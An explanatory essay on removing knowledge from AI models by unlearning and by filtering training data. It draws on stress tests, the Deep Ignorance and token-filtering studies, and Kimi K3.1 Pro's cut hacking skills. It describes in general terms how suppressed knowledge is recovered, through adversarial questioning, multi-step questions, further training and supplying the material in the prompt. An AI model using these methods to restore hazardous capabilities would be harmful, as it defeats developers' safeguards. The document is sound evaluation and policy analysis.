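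Another method, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), trains the model so that text on the unwanted subject produces internal activity close to a random vector, while other text produces much the same activity as before.

A developer can also put a filter around the model without changing its weights. But a filter that blocks pictures of Spiderman has to recognize Spiderman, and one that blocks a man's address may need a stored copy of the address. The system then still contains the information its operator wants to hide.

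The law sometimes requires a company only to suppress information, not delete it. In 2019 the Court of Justice of the European Union considered people's requests to remove links about themselves from Google's search results. Google had to hide the links from searchers in the EU, but it did not necessarily have to delete the information from its storage. A chatbot company could similarly filter what its model tells users. This would not work for a developer who publishes the model's weights, because anyone who downloads them can run the model without the filter.

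### Whether the knowledge comes back

Developers usually check unlearning by asking a model direct questions about the removed subject. To find out how much this misses, Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya (2026), in *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms*, applied five methods to two open models. They used WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge related to weapons and hacking, on which guessing earns 25%. They then tried several ways of drawing out the suppressed answers, and added 100 harmless questions on closely related topics in each subject. Llama 3 8B gave these results in biology:

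| Unlearning method | Correct on direct questions | Correct under the most effective pressure | Correct on harmless related questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69% | not tested | 100% |
| RMU | 25% | 28% | 26% |
| ELM | 33% | 49% | 48% |
| NPO | 29% | 54% | 36% |
| SimNPO | 26% | 60% | 29% |
| OrthoGrad | 27% | 62% | 38% |

On direct questions, the methods look about equally successful. Under attempts to recover the removed knowledge, the model treated with OrthoGrad returned to 62%, not far below the untreated model, while the one treated with RMU stayed close to guessing. But RMU also did the most damage to harmless knowledge in this model, whereas an engineer who deletes a file expects the other files to remain intact. After RMU, the model's score on a broad test of general knowledge fell from 60% to 40%.

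A language model wrote the harmless questions. A human expert checked the ones on computer security, but none checked the ones in biology. On the computer security questions, the same model's score fell from 97% to between 25% and 77%, depending on the method.

Other recent tests also show that low scores on direct questions can be misleading. In *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026) tested methods that did very well on a standard measure of forgetting, and found that most of the supposedly forgotten information could still be recovered, almost as much as from the untreated model. In *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that removed facts leaked through questions that take several steps to answer. For example, a model that no longer names the town where someone was born might still name the country.

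Further training is a harder test, and it matters most for open models, whose weights anyone can change. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) cites a 2024 experiment by Deeb and Roger in which more than 88% of the unlearned knowledge returned after further training. When a little training restores far more than it could have taught, the knowledge must still have been in the weights. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, reports that another evaluation also found that unlearning mostly obscures knowledge, much as ordinary safety training does.

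The knowledge can even return by accident. Companies often train open models further on their own documents, and that alone can undo some safeguards.

*Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2026), another survey, warns that when a developer handles deletion requests one after another, later deletions may restore material removed earlier. It also notes that WMDP measures whether a model can answer questions about hazards, not whether it can help someone cause harm. A low score is therefore weak evidence that the knowledge is permanently gone or that the model poses little practical danger.

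### Leaving material out of training

Filtering the training data avoids the difficulty of finding knowledge in the weights, because a dataset, unlike a model, is a collection of files. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) ran the largest open test of this method in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens, and tried to keep them from learning biology that could be relevant to weapons. The material they filtered out was a fairly harmless stand-in for truly dangerous knowledge.

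Their filter first looked for terms from a blocklist, such as "pathogen". The strictest version removed every document that contained at least two of these terms, about 8.4% of the documents in the main phase of training. A milder version, used for part of the data, ran a small classifier on the suspicious documents to select which ones to keep. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed for training.

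The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general tests but much worse on the biology questions. Always picking the longest answer gets 46% on the biology part of WMDP, so the researchers dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also tested the models without showing them the options.

The researchers then trained the filtered models on the missing subject. After 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, or the length of 3,000 novels, this training had still not undone the effect of the filtering. Safeguards added after the original training had failed with less than a tenth as much training. Ordinary further training on Wikipedia text also quickly weakened those safeguards, but it did not restore the missing knowledge in the filtered models.

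Filtering failed to protect against information in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions with a language model's help, each based on the summary of a biology paper. The filtered models had no stored knowledge of the subject, but they answered well when the prompt included the summary. A second safeguard, which scrambles a model's internal activity on dangerous text, made the models much worse at using the summaries. No combination of safeguards withstood every attack the researchers tried.

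#### Filtering words instead of documents

A harmless document can contain a few sentences on a forbidden subject. GPT-2 picked up some basic French from phrases quoted in the English documents it was trained on. Rathi and Radford (2026) recall this example in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. They therefore removed individual tokens from the training data, using medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject and trying to preserve knowledge of biology.

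The largest model tested had 1.8 billion weights. After token filtering, it predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation. With whole documents removed instead, it matched an unfiltered model trained with about one-thirtieth. Both kinds of filtering worked better as the models grew, which is encouraging for developers of much larger models, but the trend may not hold for models a thousand times larger.

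Glarou and Jaggi (2026) report a less encouraging result in *DETER*. They also filtered out medical documents, then measured how much medical text the filtered model had to be trained on to predict such text as well as an unfiltered model. For a model with about a billion weights, 100,000 tokens were enough, the length of a novel. Applying RMU to the filtered model raised this only to about 150,000 tokens, so the method, which held up well against questions, did little against further training.

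Differences between the tests probably explain much of the gap between one novel and 3,000. A model can get better at predicting medical articles by learning their vocabulary and style, whereas O'Brien and colleagues asked about particular facts. The models and subjects also differed. A claim that filtering "lasts" for a certain number of tokens therefore means little without a description of what the model had to relearn.

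Glarou and Jaggi got a much stronger effect by training against the subject as well as filtering it out. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step of gradient ascent on medical documents. The billion-weight model then needed 2.09 million tokens to catch up, about 20 times as many as with filtering alone. It lost little general ability, though it did somewhat worse in biology. The library analogy doesn't fit this method, because the developer keeps the dangerous material and uses it to make the subject harder to learn.

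### Hacking skill in Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026 a commercial developer published figures on filtering for a far larger model. The Chinese company Moonshot removed material related to cyberattacks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open model built on its earlier Kimi K3, which has nearly 3 trillion weights. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results of Moonshot's test, in which a model has to exploit real software flaws:

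| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but removed only about a sixth of its improvement over K3. The release therefore still gave the public a much better hacking model than K3.

This is roughly what we would expect if exploiting a flaw depends mostly on general programming skill. Someone who can read unfamiliar code, find the mistake in it and test a fix already has much of what an attacker needs. Moonshot wanted K3.1 Pro to be good at programming, and on one test of coding agents it came within a point of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Removing texts about cyberattacks leaves that skill in place. Another, simpler reason the result fits the library picture poorly is that K3.1 Pro was built on K3, so cuts made only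 in the later training would not have removed what K3 had already learned about hacking.

O'Brien and colleagues make a related distinction between knowledge and tendencies. They suggest that filtering training data works for precise facts, which come from few documents, but not for tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to help with harmful requests, which a model can show without special knowledge. In some studies, models trained on data with toxic text filtered out were easier to provoke into bad behavior than unfiltered ones. Hacking seems to need both particular facts and broad skill, which may be why filtering had a modest effect on it.

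### Facts that no document states

A filter can remove every statement of a fact but still leave enough evidence for a model to infer it. Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, tested this by fine-tuning GPT-3.5 on distances between known cities and places given labels such as "City 50337". One example gave the distance from City 50337 to Sydney as 16,900 kilometers. No example gave the city's real name or its country.

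A single distance puts the city on a circle around Sydney. A second distance, from another city, leaves two points where the circles cross, and a third determines which is correct. The researchers used about 5,000 examples for each unknown place, all involving known cities at least 2,000 kilometers away. The model could then often identify City 50337 as Paris and answer questions about its country and food, without any of the distances in its input and without writing out its reasoning.

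In another task, each training example recorded flips of a coin, and the model learned to report how biased the coin was. The ability was unreliable, and the model failed on some of the mathematical functions in a third task. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on the tasks used to test both.

The experiment shows that removing explicit statements of a fact does not always keep it out of a model, but it is weak evidence that a model would rediscover a dangerous procedure. GPT-3.5 had already been trained on a great deal of information about Paris and only had to connect a new label to it. A laboratory method not described in the remaining documents would be much harder to reconstruct.

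Later work found that models make other inferences across documents. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) describes models that could state a pattern in their own behavior after training only on examples of it. It also describes models that gave more weight to sources that other training examples had shown to be reliable. A filter would also miss subliminal learning, such as when a model developed a preference for cats from training on lists of numbers.

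Models can also work things out after training. The systems that proved new theorems in 2026 can reason for a long time and combine many facts, and they do this much better than a 2025 model with 6.9 billion weights could. Bogen and colleagues point out that a high school chemistry course contains enough information to derive the formulas of some toxic molecules. Removing high school chemistry to prevent this would also make the model useless to chemistry students.

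The same difficulty arises with copyrighted characters, which can appear in other people's photographs even when a studio's own pictures are left out of the training data. CommonCanvas is an image generator trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licenses, which permit reuse. Its training data contained no unlicensed studio pictures of Mickey Mouse, but it did contain visitors' photographs from places such as Disney World. When a user enters "Mickey Mouse", the model can produce a recognizable Mickey.

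### Whether raising the cost is enough

Defenders of filtering can reply that it does not have to be perfect. Many people who might misuse a model have little money or training, and an obstacle that takes weeks to overcome may stop them. That reply is reasonable, but its strength depends on which part of the work takes the most time, money or skill.

O'Brien and colleagues think that good training material may be harder to get than computing power for someone who wants to teach a model dangerous knowledge. They concede that anyone who can run a hundred steps of further training has the equipment and skill to run several thousand more at little extra cost. But the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make, even though their content is fairly harmless, and a collection of dangerous material would probably require rarer expertise.

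If one group restores the missing knowledge to an open model and publishes the new weights, anyone could download them, and nobody can recall the copies. But a group with enough expertise to assemble the material needed to restore the knowledge has less need of the model. The difficulty of restoring the knowledge is therefore most useful as a barrier to people who have no expert to help them and no altered copy to download.

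Researchers also disagree about how much it matters that filtering fails when the dangerous information is in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues argue that the model adds little if an attacker can find a dangerous text by searching, because a person could simply read it. Bogen and colleagues describe a user who already has a recipe for a toxic molecule but does not understand parts of it. A model that never learned the recipe may still help a great deal by explaining those parts. Filtering is thus more valuable for information that is hard to find than for information that is easy to find but hard to understand.

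Filtering also makes a model less useful to legitimate users, because a model trained without virology texts cannot help much with vaccine research. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company that keeps its weights private could train a filtered model and give trusted researchers access to a separate database of sensitive texts. The model's ability to use text in its prompt is a weakness in an open model, but here it would let the company decide who gets help with sensitive topics.

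The argument for making knowledge harder to get from a model holds for precise knowledge that is hard to find elsewhere, especially if the developer adds other safeguards. It is much weaker for general skills such as programming, as the Kimi result illustrates.

### What a rule can require

A privacy regulator can reasonably require a company to delete a person's records from its training data and leave them out of the next model. For the current model, the regulator has to choose between retraining, which removes the records' influence, and suppression, which a company can put in place sooner. Bogen and colleagues expect judges and policymakers to ask whether a developer made reasonable best efforts, instead of imposing huge fines for any output that resembles the deleted data. That approach is sound for accidental output, provided the tests include indirect questions. If regulators find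 that the weights contain personal data, a company should not be able to present suppression as erasure.

A court can also order a company to destroy a whole model. The file analogy is accurate only for this kind of deletion, since the weights are a file. Destroying the model is a drastic response to one person's complaint, and it does not affect copies that other people have already downloaded.

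For open models, the evidence supports filtering before release, because the weights are much harder to fix afterwards. It does not support a promise that a model can do everything except one dangerous thing. A developer that claims to have removed a capability should publish results for an otherwise identical model trained without the filtering, as Moonshot did. K3's 33.3% and the released model's 81% alone would not have been enough for the public to tell whether the filtering had any effect.
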